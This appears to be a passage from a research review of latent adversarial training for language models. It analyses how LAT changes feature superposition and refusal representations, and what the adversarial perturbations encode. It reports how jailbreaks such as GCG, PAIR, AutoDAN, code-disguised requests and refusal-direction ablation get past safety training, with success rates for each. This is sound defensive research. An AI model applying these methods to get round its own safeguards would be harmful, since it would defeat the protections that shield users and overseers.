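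The experiment's settings make the exact match less surprising. The attack has a length of about 1, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so the adversary can erase or fake any weak feature, and the network gains little by storing something so unreliable. The experiment shows that robust training can reduce superposition by discarding features, but not that the features discarded in a real model would be the ones people find meaningless. A language model might represent a rare but recognisable concept weakly, and robust training could remove it.

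*Feature Purification* offers a rival theory in which adversarial training drops no features. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) proved that, in two-layer networks on an artificial classification task, ordinary training gives each neuron a useful feature plus a "dense mixture" of small contributions from many others. The mixture barely affects clean inputs, but an adversary can exploit it. Adversarial training removes the mixture and leaves the rest of the feature in place. The underlying features in their task are orthogonal, so the weakness comes from how gradient descent learns, not from a shortage of dimensions. This theory is closer to fine-tuning than the toy models are, because adversarial training starts from a network that has already learned the task. In two image networks, most neurons' weights pointed in nearly the same direction before and after adversarial training, with typical similarities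 above 0.8.

### Evidence from image networks

Nobody can list the true features of a real network, so researchers estimate superposition with SAEs. Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on ResNet18 image classifiers that other researchers had trained against attacks of different sizes. With the same number of active features, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust classifiers with less error. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they can think of no other explanation. However, activations that vary along fewer directions would also be easier to reconstruct, whether or not the features overlapped less.

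In the same experiments, clean images activated an average of 126 SAE features in the last stage of the network, while images altered by a multi-step attack activated 351. The interference account predicts this increase, but an SAE might also use many features to represent any activation unlike those it was trained on.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that robust training can also increase the number of features. They count "effective features" by taking each SAE feature's share pᵢ of the total activation and computing

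F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Four equally active features give F = 4. If one feature accounts for 97% of the activation and the other three for 1% each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives their measure of superposition.

Adversarial training as much as doubled the number of effective features on two-class problems, but reduced it by up to 60% on ten-class problems. The effect also depended on network size. Single-layer networks with 8 units lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on ten kinds of image, early layers lost up to half their effective features, and the number in late layers grew up to fourfold. The late gains vanished when Bereska and colleagues cut the network to a quarter of its width. They conclude that networks with spare capacity add defensive features, while those without it prune features.

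This may be compatible with Gorton and Lewis's result, since their ResNets had to distinguish 1,000 classes and probably had less spare capacity. But the two studies use different measures, and neither tests this explanation. Bereska and colleagues also report patterns they cannot explain, such as feature counts that rise under moderate adversarial training and fall under stronger training. Their results show that robustness does not always reduce the number of features, and weaken the inference from robustness to interpretability. If robust image models are easier to interpret even when they have more features, something other than reduced superposition must be responsible.

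Fine-tuning may hardly change the features at all. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, fine-tuned a vision transformer on 10,000 blurred or noisy images for up to ten epochs (passes through the data). The strongest blur training raised accuracy on blurred images from 65% to 75%, and the correct class emerged at an earlier layer. But the similarities between SAE activations for each clean image and its blurred copy had almost the same distribution as in the original model. At least at the layer they examined, blur disturbed the representation about as much as before fine-tuning.

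This counter-evidence is weaker than the word "adversarial" in the title suggests, because blur and random noise are fixed corruptions, not perturbations chosen to exploit the model's weaknesses. The similarity measure also cannot show whether the features stayed the same, since a model could replace many of them and still have the same similarity between clean and blurred images.

### The circuitry-removal hypothesis

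The reasoning behind LAT relies on later representations being "compressed, abstract, and structured", as Casper and colleagues put it, and does not involve superposition. Sheshadri and colleagues hypothesise that LAT helps to remove the circuitry behind unwanted behaviour, and there is a plausible mechanism for this. Suppose a perturbation activates the circuitry that produces bomb instructions. The loss is then high because that circuitry is active, and one way for the weight update to lower the loss is to weaken it.

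The update could also lower the loss and leave the circuitry in place, by blocking its output in a later layer, cutting the route by which the perturbation reached it, or strengthening refusal enough to override it. The argument depends on the adversary activating the same circuitry as a real jailbreak or trigger, but the adversary could find an unrelated way to produce the harmful words. Sheshadri and colleagues wrote that their results "support but do not yet confirm" the hypothesis, and left the analysis of mechanisms to future work. Their evidence was how the models behaved under attack, under triggers and after brief retraining.

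Interference may matter less to a latent adversary than to one that changes inputs. In the two-feature example, an adversary with access to the activations can add (0.3, 0), which raises the reading of A by 0.3 whatever the direction of B. Separating the features at the perturbed layer would therefore not protect a model against a push along its refusal direction. It could still help in later layers, which receive the perturbation mixed into their ordinary input. So even if superposition explains much of the vulnerability of image classifiers, LAT may put less pressure on a model to reduce superposition than adversarial training on inputs does.

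### What each account predicts for a language model

The accounts lead to different expectations about a language model after LAT. The table also includes the wrapper account, which Jain and colleagues proposed for ordinary fine-tuning.

| Account | Expected change after LAT | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Less superposition | Fewer features or less overlap, mainly after the perturbed layers | A much more robust model with the same overlap |
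| Capacity-dependent change | More features where the model has capacity to spare, fewer where it does not | The same change regardless of capacity |
| Purification | The same features, in slightly cleaner directions | Many features vanish or new ones appear |
| Circuitry removal | The machinery behind the unwanted behaviour is gone, and most other features remain | A small edit or brief retraining quickly restores the behaviour |
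| Wrapper | The old machinery remains, but something blocks or redirects its output | No edit or brief retraining restores the behaviour |

The capacity-dependent account is hard to apply. Deciding whether to refuse is a simple task for a model with 8 billion parameters, which suggests that LAT would add features. But the model must also keep its ability to predict ordinary text, which may leave it no spare capacity. More than one account can also be true at once. For example, a model could add a wrapper around one behaviour and slightly purify its other features.

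None of these accounts guarantees concept-like representations. Less overlap between features would make it easier to tell what a feature responds to, but the feature could still respond to the names of toxic chemicals rather than the intention to harm. Removing the circuitry behind an unwanted behaviour would eliminate that behaviour without making the remaining refusal mechanism any more concept-like.

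### Why a short fine-tune may behave differently

Gorton and Lewis trained their toy networks from scratch for 150,000 steps, so the features formed under attack. LAT starts from a model that already has features, and it is brief. Sheshadri and colleagues' backdoor runs lasted 1,024 steps with 16 examples each. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), Elimadi's later experiment on GPT-2 Small, also starts from a pretrained model, but it updates every weight over a billion tokens.

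Many fine-tuning runs also freeze the original weights and train only adapters, which are small sets of added weights. A typical low-rank adapter can change a layer's output along only a few directions, perhaps 16 out of 4,096. That is enough to add or strengthen a refusal signal, but not to move thousands of overlapping features away from one another.

Short fine-tuning can leave features almost fixed even when every weight is free to change. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) found that fine-tuning with prompts often follows kernel dynamics, in which the weights move so little that the output changes almost linearly with them. Training then mostly reweights features the model already has. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) reports a check of similar behaviour in Llama-3-8B. These results concern ordinary fine-tuning, but an adversary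 might force larger changes.

Some evidence suggests that robustness requires changes to a model's features. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that, on their artificial task, the kernel version of their network cannot resist perturbations that the full network can learn to withstand. Experiments on image models in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (2023) support this. Adversarial fine-tuning with few trainable weights struggled to produce robustness unless the pretrained model was already robust, and training only a final linear layer on a standard model gave less than 5% accuracy under attack. Updating all the weights worked best when starting from a standard model, as LAT on a language model usually does. A LAT adapter may therefore make a model refuse more reliably through a simpler change than reorganising its features, and that change may work against the attacks in the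 test but not against a stronger adversary.

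## Inspecting the perturbations: do they carry meaning?

LAT trains a model to withstand the perturbations an adversary finds, so its effect on representations depends partly on what those perturbations are. If the perturbation for a bomb request makes the model process the request as harmless, training acts on the model's representation of harm. If the perturbation is instead an arbitrary pattern of numbers that happens to produce the adversary's target words, training may only make the model less sensitive to such patterns. Researchers could save and examine the perturbations during any LAT run, but the available evidence about them is indirect.

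A perturbation could carry meaning in three senses. It may lie along a direction that researchers have already linked to a concept, such as the refusal direction. It is reachable if some real text would put the model in the same state. It is decodable if tools that translate activations into words or SAE features turn it into something a person could name.

A perturbation can have one of these properties without the others. Refusal ablation follows a known concept direction by construction, but there may be no prompt that changes only the component along that direction. A string of gibberish can produce a state that is reachable but that nobody can interpret.

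### Why a perturbation need not mean anything

Text cannot produce most possible activations. If a model's activations have 512 entries of 16 bits each, one activation can take 2^8192 values. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each token supplies about 15.6 bits, so there are about 2^312 prompts of 20 tokens. Even if every prompt produced a different activation, these prompts would cover almost none of the possible activations.

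*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) searched for prompts that would exactly reproduce activations shifted by steering vectors (fixed vectors added to change behaviour), including a refusal vector. Results from both of its search methods suggest that no such prompts exist. However, a prompt that only came close to the shifted activations might have the same effect on the model's answer, and that would be enough for LAT.

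The size of the space also gives an adversary a great deal of freedom. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much. He took strings of random tokens, added an optimised perturbation to the activations of the first few, and tried to make the model continue with another random string. The number of output tokens he could dictate with 50% success followed a simple law:

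t = κ · f · a / n

Here a is the number of tokens whose activations he perturbed, f is the fraction of entries he could change in each, and n is the number of contexts that one perturbation had to control at once. The constant κ depends on the model. In Pythia-1.4B it was about 128, so changing one token's activations could determine the next 128 tokens exactly.

Fort explains this by comparing the number of bits in the input and the output. One activation in Pythia-1.4B has 2,048 entries of 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits, and choosing one output token takes 15.6 bits. If every bit of input controlled one bit of output, a single activation could determine about 2,100 tokens. The measured figure is 128 tokens, so each bit of output requires about 16 bits of input. Across eight models with between 33 million and 2.8 billion parameters, controlling one token took between 15 and 48 activation entries.

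The adversary in targeted LAT can set far more entries than that. Each activation in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 entries, so an adversary that perturbs four layers of a 20-token prompt can set 327,680 numbers. Controlling the first ten tokens of the answer may be enough to turn a refusal into compliance. At 48 entries per token, that would take 480 numbers, so the adversary has nearly 700 times as many as it needs. Very many perturbations probably work, and the objective does not favour ones that a person would recognise.

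This calculation stretches Fort's results in two ways. He did not limit the size of the perturbations, whereas a LAT adversary must stay within a bound, which rules out many solutions. His main experiments also perturbed activations directly after the embedding layer, although he reports that attacks on later layers worked equally well. Still, the random targets show clearly that a perturbation can work without expressing a concept, since a vector that makes a model recite 128 unrelated tokens acts as a code for that string.

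A perturbation's effect on behaviour is not enough to identify what it represents, because many unrelated directions can have nearly the same effect. The 2024 post *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* describes perturbations of an early layer optimised only to change later activations as much as possible. Some produced behaviours that are easy to name, such as overriding safety training or triggering a backdoor. This is encouraging for LAT because it suggests that a search over activations can find mechanisms the model already has. But a follow-up, *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, started from one such vector, which made the model write code, and found hundreds of others at right angles to it and to one another, all with very similar effects.

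### Keeping perturbations realistic

LAT's developers tried three ways of keeping perturbed activations realistic. The simplest, used by Casper and colleagues, clips each entry of an activation to its range in the current batch. This excludes extreme values but not unrealistic combinations of values. For example, if two entries always rise and fall together between −1 and 1, clipping leaves the point (1, −1) unchanged even though no text produces anything like it.

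Casper and colleagues' normalised distance, which made no clear difference, adjusts for how much each neuron varies but has the same blind spot. Whitening, which Sheshadri and colleagues tested, also accounts for entries that vary together. It uses principal component analysis to find the directions uᵢ along which activations vary and the variance λᵢ along each. The adversary then chooses a vector z within the bound, and the perturbation is

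δ = Σᵢ √λᵢ zᵢ uᵢ, where ‖z‖ ≤ ε

Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 0.1 along another. An ordinary L2 bound of 2 allows a move of 0.2 standard deviations along the first or 20 along the second, which is far outside the normal range. With whitening, the same bound allows a move of 2 standard deviations along either.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested whitening by measuring how well models unlearned the Harry Potter books. The table shows general knowledge on the MMLU benchmark (higher is better) and familiarity with the books when the prompt includes a summary of them or the opening lines of the first book (lower is better).

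| Model | MMLU | Familiarity after summary | Familiarity after opening lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.467 | 0.575 | 0.705 |
| Unlearning without LAT | 0.456 | 0.116 | 0.032 |
| Unlearning with LAT, ordinary bound | 0.439 | 0.039 | 0.028 |
| Unlearning with adapters, without LAT | 0.432 | 0.130 | 0.095 |
| Unlearning with adapters and whitened LAT | 0.440 | 0.119 | 0.083 |

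With the ordinary bound, LAT cut familiarity after a summary by two-thirds but lowered MMLU by 1.7 points. With whitening, it cut familiarity by less than a tenth and did not lower MMLU. The whitened adversary may have been too weak, or the low-rank adapters may have limited what the model could learn from it. No run combined adapters with the ordinary bound, so the results cannot distinguish between these explanations. Sheshadri and colleagues also did not inspect the perturbations, so it is unknown whether whitening steered the adversary toward coherent features, as they had hoped.

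Later work has not settled on a better constraint. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), which uses LAT as a comparison method, goes back to a plain L2 bound of 6.0 at the embeddings and three later layers. How large this bound is in practice depends on the length of the activations. A perturbation of length 6 is small compared with an activation of length 100, but twice as long as an activation of length 3. This is part of what Casper and colleagues meant when they wrote that the size of a perturbation is hard to interpret.

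### Making perturbations readable

A more direct approach is to let the adversary move only in directions that already have names. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, did this for LSTMs, an older type of language network, by perturbing word embeddings. For each word in a sentence, they took the directions dₖ from its embedding to those of the ten nearest words. The adversary could only choose the weights αₖ in

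r = Σₖ αₖ dₖ

so every perturbation was a blend of word substitutions. In a positive film review, the strongest push on "better" was towards "worse". In a test of grammatical error detection, it moved "practise" towards "play", which was the right correction. Without the restriction, the closest match for the perturbation of "practise" was the misspelt "UNFORTUNETELY".

The unreadable perturbations were nevertheless almost as useful for training. On one set of film reviews, the error rate was 7.05% without adversarial training, 6.12% with unrestricted perturbations and 6.08% with restricted ones. The restriction helped more on two other sets of reviews and slightly worsened results on an encyclopedia classification task. Training against perturbations can therefore improve a model even when nobody knows what they represent, so LAT's success in behavioural tests is poor evidence that its perturbations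 are meaningful.

Readable perturbations can also have senseless effects. In one of Sato and colleagues' examples, replacing "this sorry movie" with "that sorry movie" changed the classifier's prediction from negative to positive, although the substitution has nothing to do with whether the film is bad. The perturbations are readable because the method can return only words. The residual stream of a modern model has no ready-made dictionary to restrict the search in this way, and SAE features are the nearest equivalent.

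Sheshadri and colleagues suggest a different restriction, which is to use universal perturbations that each have to work on many prompts. They speculate that these would be easier to interpret than perturbations fitted to a single prompt and might better target the main mechanisms behind unwanted outputs. Fort's law gives some support to this idea. With κ at 128, one perturbed activation shared between eight contexts should control about 16 arbitrary tokens in each. Shared between 1,000 contexts, it should control only about an eighth of a token in each, so a perturbation that still worked would have to exploit something the prompts had in common. Fort tested only up to eight contexts, where a shared perturbation could still force a different random string in each. A universal perturbation would therefore have to cover many prompts before its success implied much about shared structure.

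### Do attacks move activations along the refusal direction?

The most detailed evidence linking attacks to a known concept comes from Yu and colleagues, who analysed jailbreaks before designing ReFAT. They applied four attacks to 400 harmful requests. One searches for a suffix of tokens using gradients, another has a second language model rewrite the request, a third evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, and the last uses templates written by people. For each attack, they kept the prompts that succeeded and computed the average change in activation at the last token:

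shift = mean of h(attacked prompt) − mean of h(original prompt)

They then measured the cosine between this shift and the reversed refusal direction, which points from harmful to harmless requests. In all three models they tested, this cosine was well above the shift's cosine with a control direction. The alignment appeared at all but the earliest layers. To get the control direction, they split the pooled harmful and harmless prompts into two random groups and subtracted one group's mean activation from the other's. This control is sensible because it reflects how activations actually vary, unlike a vector of random numbers.

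Still, the comparison leaves out failed jailbreaks. If they shift activations in the same direction by the same amount, the shift is a by-product of rewriting the prompt and does not explain why some jailbreaks succeed. The result also depends on which refusal direction is used. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reported that directions separating refused harmful requests from answered harmless ones had an average cosine of only about 0.10 with directions separating refused harmless requests from answered ones. Yu and colleagues computed their direction by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones, so it may represent harmfulness more than refusal.

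Their second experiment tested causation. They ran the successful jailbreaks again, but reset the refusal component at each layer to its average for the original harmful requests. All four attacks then mostly failed. Arditi and colleagues could make a model refuse a harmless question by adding the refusal direction, so the reset might force the model to refuse whatever route the jailbreak took. Yu and colleagues report that general performance barely changed, with Llama-3-8B's score on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended answers, going from 7.24 to 7.07. A model that refused everything would have scored far worse. However, their table labels the altered models as ablated, while the text cites the formula for the reset, so it is unclear which intervention produced the scores.

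Together, the two experiments make it likely that many jailbreaks work at least partly by making harmful requests look harmless to the model. But both experiments concern text attacks, and a latent adversary might elicit the same answer without changing how the model interprets the prompt.

### Ranking the refusal direction against random vectors

Yu and colleagues' comparison of the refusal direction with 99 random vectors is more directly relevant to latent perturbations. For each harmful request that a model refused, they added vectors of length one to the residual stream and ranked them by how much each reduced the model's tendency to refuse rather than comply. Refusal directions from the last few layers ranked near the top.

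This ranking can establish little, because random vectors do far less damage than the most damaging direction. In d dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and any fixed direction is typically about 1/√d. Llama-3-8B has 4,096 dimensions, which gives 1/64, or about 0.016. For a small perturbation, the damage is roughly proportional to its cosine with the most damaging direction, so a typical random vector does about 1.6% of the greatest possible damage, and the most damaging of 99 does about 4%.

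A direction with a cosine of 0.05 to the most damaging direction would do only a twentieth of the possible damage, but it would still do more than any of the 99 random vectors about 93% of the time. With a cosine of 0.1, it would almost always rank first. A perturbation that ranks first could therefore be nearly the worst possible or ten times weaker than the worst. A gradient search with the same size limit would show which it is closer to.

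Two further details weaken the experiment's link to training. Ablation removes the whole refusal component, however large, so a test with vectors of length one does not reproduce it. The printed formula adds the refusal direction, although an attack would have to subtract it, so the exact comparison is unclear. ReFAT may still be an effective training method, but this experiment gives little reason to think that a LAT adversary would find the refusal direction on its own.

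### Decoding the perturbations from a LAT run

A literature search found no study that has decoded the perturbations from a LAT run. The experiment would take fairly little extra compute, since every run already computes them. Researchers would save the perturbations at several points in training and repeat each search from different random starting points. If the searches for one request converged on similar vectors, that would suggest that the adversary reliably finds some structure in the model. If they produced unrelated vectors that worked equally well, that would fit Fort's picture of arbitrary codes.

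To test for a known concept, researchers could first compute the cosine between each perturbation and several versions of the refusal direction. A cosine of 0.3 would be far above chance in 4,096 dimensions, but only 9% of the perturbation's squared length would lie along the refusal direction. To see whether that part matters, they could remove it and check whether the rest still makes the model comply. To judge whether real prompts could produce the perturbed activations, they could measure how far each one lies from the nearest activations in a large collection of real prompts, including successful jailbreaks.

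Several tools could help decode the perturbations. The logit lens, described in the survey *Interpretation Meets Safety* (2025), applies the model's final output matrix to an intermediate activation to show which words that activation makes most likely. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, made this more reliable by training a small translator for each layer. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) fine-tuned a language model to answer questions about activations in ordinary English, so one could ask it how adding the perturbation seems to change a request.

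Interpreting perturbations with SAEs needs more care. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) found that steering vectors are much shorter than the activations on which SAEs are trained. They also lack the components that all activations share, because subtracting one activation from another cancels them, and rescaling does not restore them. A LAT perturbation is also a difference between two activations, so it would be better to compare the SAE features of the activation with and without the perturbation. Even then, the perturbed activation may be too unusual for the SAE to describe well, and random perturbations of the same size would be a necessary control.

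Perturbations from targeted LAT are also hard to interpret because the adversary is optimised to make a particular harmful completion likely. In Llama-2-7B-chat, it perturbs layers as late as 30 out of 32, where it can raise the probability of that completion's words almost directly. Finding "Sure" or "explosive" in the decoded perturbation would then show only what the adversary was optimised to produce. Features that recur across requests with different completions, such as one for fiction or for permission, would be more informative, especially in the earlier layers. Researchers could then split each perturbation into the part these features account for and the remainder, and apply each part separately. If the remainder alone made the model comply, the readable features would not be what made the attack work.

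## Geometry and ablation: how refusal is stored after training

Several groups have studied models trained with LAT, but not the perturbations. Most of this work concerns refusal and uses two kinds of measurement. Geometric measurements show how a model's activations differ between harmful and harmless prompts, for example whether most of the difference lies along one direction. Refusal ablation, which earlier sections treated as an attack or a training method, can also measure how much a model's refusals depend on the direction that researchers remove.

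A positive result from ablation is easier to interpret than a negative one. If ablating a direction makes a model stop refusing and the model still writes coherent answers, its refusals depended on that direction. If the model keeps refusing, it may be using information outside that direction, or the researchers may have ablated the wrong one. The difference of means only estimates the direction a model uses, and the estimate may be more accurate for some models than others.

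### Three versions of Llama-2

The most direct study of LAT and refusal, *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025), used three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat. The first was the original model, which already had Meta's safety training. The second had an adapter trained under perturbations of the token embeddings. The third had an adapter trained with untargeted LAT on the residual stream at layer 4, the layer that had worked best for Casper and colleagues. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues trained both adapters with Casper and colleagues' code.

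They took each model's refusal direction from the last token in layer 14 of 32, using 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset, each paired with an ordinary instruction from the Alpaca dataset. They then ablated that direction at every layer and token while the model responded to 520 harmful requests, 420 from AdvBench and 100 written by GPT-4.

They also applied singular value decomposition (SVD) to the differences in activation between the two prompts in each pair. SVD finds perpendicular directions, called components. The first component accounts for as much of these differences as possible, and the second for as much as possible of what remains.

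| Model | First component | Second component | Refusals after ablating the model's own direction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.43% | 4.76% | 20.38% | 16.91–23.85% |
| Embedding-space training | 43.76% | 4.79% | 38.08% | 33.91–42.25% |
| LAT | about 54% | about 20% | 16.92% | 13.71–20.13% |

Abbas and colleagues concluded that LAT had concentrated refusal, and that this made the model more vulnerable to ablation of its own refusal direction. They had expected LAT to spread refusal over many directions and so make it harder to ablate. Layer 14 remained the most effective source of the direction in all three models, so LAT does not seem to have moved refusal to a different depth.

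The evidence for greater vulnerability is weak. The LAT model refused 3.5 percentage points less often than the original, and the two intervals overlap. If the two sets of responses were independent samples, the standard error of the gap would be

√(0.204 × 0.796/520 + 0.169 × 0.831/520) ≈ 0.024

This gives z of about 1.4, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. A test that compared the models request by request would be more sensitive, since all three received the same requests. The intervals account only for variation from the choice of test requests. Abbas and colleagues trained one model of each kind, so the variation between LAT runs cannot be estimated from these results.

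### Exchanging directions between models

When each model's own direction is ablated, both the model and the direction differ between results. Abbas and colleagues also ablated directions taken from other models, which makes it possible to separate the two effects. The table shows how often each model still refused.

| Source of the ablated direction | Original | Embedding-space training | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
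| The same model | 20.38% | 38.08% | 16.92% |
| The original model | 20.38% | 24.04% | 25.77% |
| The LAT model | 10.77% | 13.65% | 16.92% |

When the same direction was ablated from both models, the LAT model refused more often than the original, by 5.4 points with the original's direction (z of about 2.1) and 6.2 points with the LAT direction (z of about 2.9). The LAT model also refused more often than the embedding-space model in both cases, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. LAT therefore seems to have made refusal slightly harder to ablate, although the results suggested the reverse when each model was ablated with its own direction.

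The LAT direction was also the most effective against every model. In the original model, ablating it left about half as many refusals as ablating that model's own direction (z of about 4.3). This suggests that a model's difference of means is not exactly the direction it uses to refuse. All three models probably share much of the same refusal mechanism, since each adapter makes limited changes to the same weights, and the LAT model's activations probably give a cleaner estimate of it.

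Ablating only a model's own direction can overstate its resistance. The embedding-space model's refusal rate was 38.08% with its own direction ablated, but 13.65% with the LAT direction ablated. The model depended heavily on a single direction that its own difference of means had largely missed. A fairer measure of resistance is the lowest refusal rate that any of the tested directions produced. By this measure, the LAT model was the most resistant at 16.92%, followed by the embedding-space model at 13.65% and the original at 10.77%.

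Abbas and colleagues suggest that LAT's perturbations let the model explore more of its activation space and so learn a more comprehensive representation of refusal. They call the perturbations "noise", although LAT finds them by gradient search. The study had neither a random-noise control like the one Casper and colleagues used nor a model fine-tuned on the same data without perturbations. The cleaner refusal direction could therefore come from adversarial perturbations, from perturbations of any kind, or from further fine-tuning alone.

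### Concentrated or spread out

The SVD figures can be read as showing that LAT either concentrated refusal or spread it out. The first two components account for about 74% of the differences after LAT, compared with 54% in the original model, so the representation is more concentrated. But most of the increase is in the second component. The first was about ten times as large as the second in the original model and less than three times as large after LAT, so refusal could also be described as having spread from one direction to two. The researchers used both descriptions before settling on "concentrated" in the paper.

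It is unclear whether the second component is related to refusal, because the prompt pairs were arbitrary. One pair matched a request for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities with a request for three tips on staying healthy. These prompts differ in harmfulness, topic and the kind of text they ask for. Pairing the same prompts differently would leave the difference of means unchanged but alter the individual differences that SVD analyses. The second component might therefore represent something like whether a prompt asks for code.

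It might also represent how the model refuses. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that steering along directions for different kinds of refusal gave similar refusal rates but changed how the models phrased their refusals. Ablating Llama-2's first and second components, separately and together, would show which the LAT model needs in order to refuse. Prompt pairs that differ mainly in harmfulness would also make the components easier to interpret.

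Refusal's percentage share can also change while its representation stays the same. Suppose refusal contributes 50 units to the total squared difference between prompts, and topic and style contribute another 50. If training reduces the contribution of topic and style to 40, refusal's share rises from 50% to 56%, although its contribution is still 50 units. We therefore cannot use the shares in the Llama-2 study to tell a stronger refusal signal from a weaker representation of everything else.

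Another part of the study seems to contradict the claim of greater concentration. Abbas and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA) to plot activations at layers 1, 2, 8 and 20, and harmful and harmless prompts looked less separate in the LAT model than in the others. But PCA shows the directions along which all the prompts vary most, so two groups that overlap in a two-dimensional plot can still be perfectly separable along another direction. The plots also leave out layer 14, where the refusal direction came from. Probes at each layer would be a better test of whether LAT made harmful prompts harder to distinguish from harmless ones.

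### Repetitive refusals as a rival explanation

Refusal might also become concentrated because of the wording of the training data. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, starts from the gradient that the first token of a refusal produces at the model's last layer:

g = −w_r + Wp

Here w_r is the output layer's vector for the token r that opens the refusal, W contains the vectors for all tokens, and p is the model's current prediction. If every refusal in the training data opens with "I", every example contributes the same −w_r term, so training pushes the activations for all harmful prompts in a similar direction. If refusals open with different tokens, the direction of the push varies with the opening token.

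Labunets measures concentration with the stable rank, which is the total squared length of a set of vectors divided by the portion that lies along their dominant direction. It equals 1 if all the vectors lie along one line and increases as they spread out. For the training targets, it is one divided by the frequency of the most common opening token. Eighty refusals that all begin with the same token have a stable rank of 1, while sixteen equally common opening tokens give 16. The differences between activations on harmful prompts and the harmless mean were much more concentrated, with stable ranks of about 1 to 3.

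To test the effect of training, Labunets fine-tuned copies of OLMo-2 1B Instruct, a small open model, to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. The copies learned refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens, and Labunets compared them at the point where each first reached a refusal rate of at least 60%. A greater variety of first tokens was associated with a higher stable rank and a smaller drop in refusals after ablation. The largest drop at any point in training was 55 percentage points with 8 first tokens and 37.5 with 16.

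This could explain some of the concentration after LAT, since safety training often uses many refusals with similar openings. For instance, the refusals in Sheshadri and colleagues' data all came from one chat model. But repetition alone would not explain why the embedding-space adapter, which Abbas and colleagues trained with the same code, made the first component smaller, unless the two training runs differed in data or length.

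Repetition could also interact with the adversary. If every desired answer begins with "I", the adversary can raise the loss on every prompt by pushing the activations away from that token. The weight updates would then repeatedly train the model to resist the same push. Comparing LAT with ordinary fine-tuning, each with uniform and with varied openings, would separate the effect of repetition from that of the adversary. Labunets studied one small model, did not test LAT, and cautions that stable rank does not measure how strongly a set of activations controls refusal.

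### Resisting jailbreaks while still relying on one direction

Targeted LAT produces a different pattern in Yu and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B. The table shows the success rates of ablation and the four jailbreaks they had analysed. GCG searches for a suffix, PAIR uses a second model to rewrite the prompt, and AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm.

| Model | No attack | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human-written templates | Refusal ablation |
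|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.4% | 27.1% | 29.9% | 2.07% | 7.13% | 53.3% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 4.91% | 28.3% | 29.1% | 1.45% | 7.22% | 50.8% |
| Embedding-space training | 7.39% | 11.8% | 16.1% | 0.77% | 7.98% | 36.5% |
| Targeted LAT | 3.25% | 9.06% | 20.7% | 0.10% | 6.27% | 45.0% |
| ReFAT | 7.60% | 13.3% | 11.5% | 0.85% | 5.54% | 10.4% |

LAT reduced the success of GCG by two-thirds but the success of ablation by less than a sixth. Xie and colleagues found a larger contrast when they tested LAT on the same base model. GCG's success rate fell from 24% to 2%, and the success rate of an attack that starts the model's reply with harmful text fell from 86.8% to zero. Ablating the LAT model's own refusal direction still succeeded 91.0% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the original model.

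The two studies report different success rates for ablation against the original model, 53.3% and 92.5%. They used different test requests and judges. Yu and colleagues also reset a separate direction in each layer to its average value on harmless requests, while Xie and colleagues removed a single direction completely. Such details can matter a great deal. When Arditi and colleagues built ablation permanently into the weights of Llama-2 7B, they obtained harmful answers to 22.6% of requests with the model's default system prompt and 79.9% without it. Success rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, but LAT had little effect on how well ablation worked in both comparisons on Llama-3.

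The simplest interpretation is that the LAT model still relies mainly on the refusal direction but is harder to push away from it with a prompt. Training could do this by strengthening the refusal signal, as in the earlier example where (3, 4) became (6, 4). A stronger signal would not protect the model from ablation.

A model can resist most jailbreaks while still depending on its refusal direction. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) ran six text attacks on five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters. On average, the attacks succeeded about 28% of the time against the original models, 2.08% after LAT and 3.25% after DeepRefusal, which trains models specifically to resist ablation. Resistance to ablation is therefore a poor predictor of resistance to these attacks.

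LAT did less well when Xie and colleagues disguised harmful requests as programming tasks. This attack succeeded 87.1% of the time against the original Llama-3-8B and 49.2% after LAT. A representation of harm that worked across contexts should also apply to the disguised requests, so the remaining successes are some evidence that LAT had not produced one. But the model might have represented these requests as harmful and still answered them, and measuring only its answers cannot rule that out.

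### What ReFAT's resistance means

ReFAT almost eliminated the effect of ablation on Llama-3-8B, which gave harmful answers to 7.60% of requests without ablation and 10.4% with it. The success rate of ablation fell from 85.6% to 21.1% in Mistral-7B and from 92.8% to 18.8% in Gemma-7B. ReFAT trains a model to refuse with its refusal direction ablated, and these results show that the models learned to do so, but not what they use in place of that direction.

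The model could pass the test by using a richer concept of harm or a much simpler signal, such as phrases common in harmful training requests. Yu and colleagues' sample answers show only that some part of the refusal mechanism survives ablation. When asked how to steal someone's identity, the ablated original model began with "A sneaky question!" and gave instructions. The ablated ReFAT model began in a similar tone but then refused. Ablation still affected how its reply began, but something outside the ablated direction produced the refusal.

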